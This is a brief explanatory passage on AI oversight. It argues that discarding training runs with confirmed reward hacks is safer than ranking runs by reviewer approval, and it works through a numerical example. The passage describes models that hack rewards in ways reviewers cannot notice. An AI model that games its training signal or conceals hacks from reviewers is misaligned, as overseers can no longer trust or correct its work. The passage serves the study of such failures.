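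Using checks to reject models is safer than using them to rank models. In a hypothetical set of 100 training runs, 60 are clean, 30 hack in ways that reviewers recognize half the time, and 10 hack in ways that no reviewer would notice. In the runs that hack, 1% of outputs are hacks. If the developer checks 600 outputs from each run and discards any run with a confirmed hack, this removes about 95% of the runs with recognizable hacks. Around 71 or 72 runs remain, and the share that hack falls from 40% to 16%. Most of the remaining hacking runs are the invisible kind, which now make up 14% of all runs instead of 10%, but only because other runs were removed. The checks have not created any new invisible hacks.

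Ranking the runs by reviewers' approval could do worse, because a hack that reviewers can't see but that makes answers more impressive would move a run towards the top. The same danger arises if the developer adjusts the training after every rejection and tries again until the checks find no problems. Each adjustment is then based on what reviewers notice, so the developer is slowly training against them by hand.
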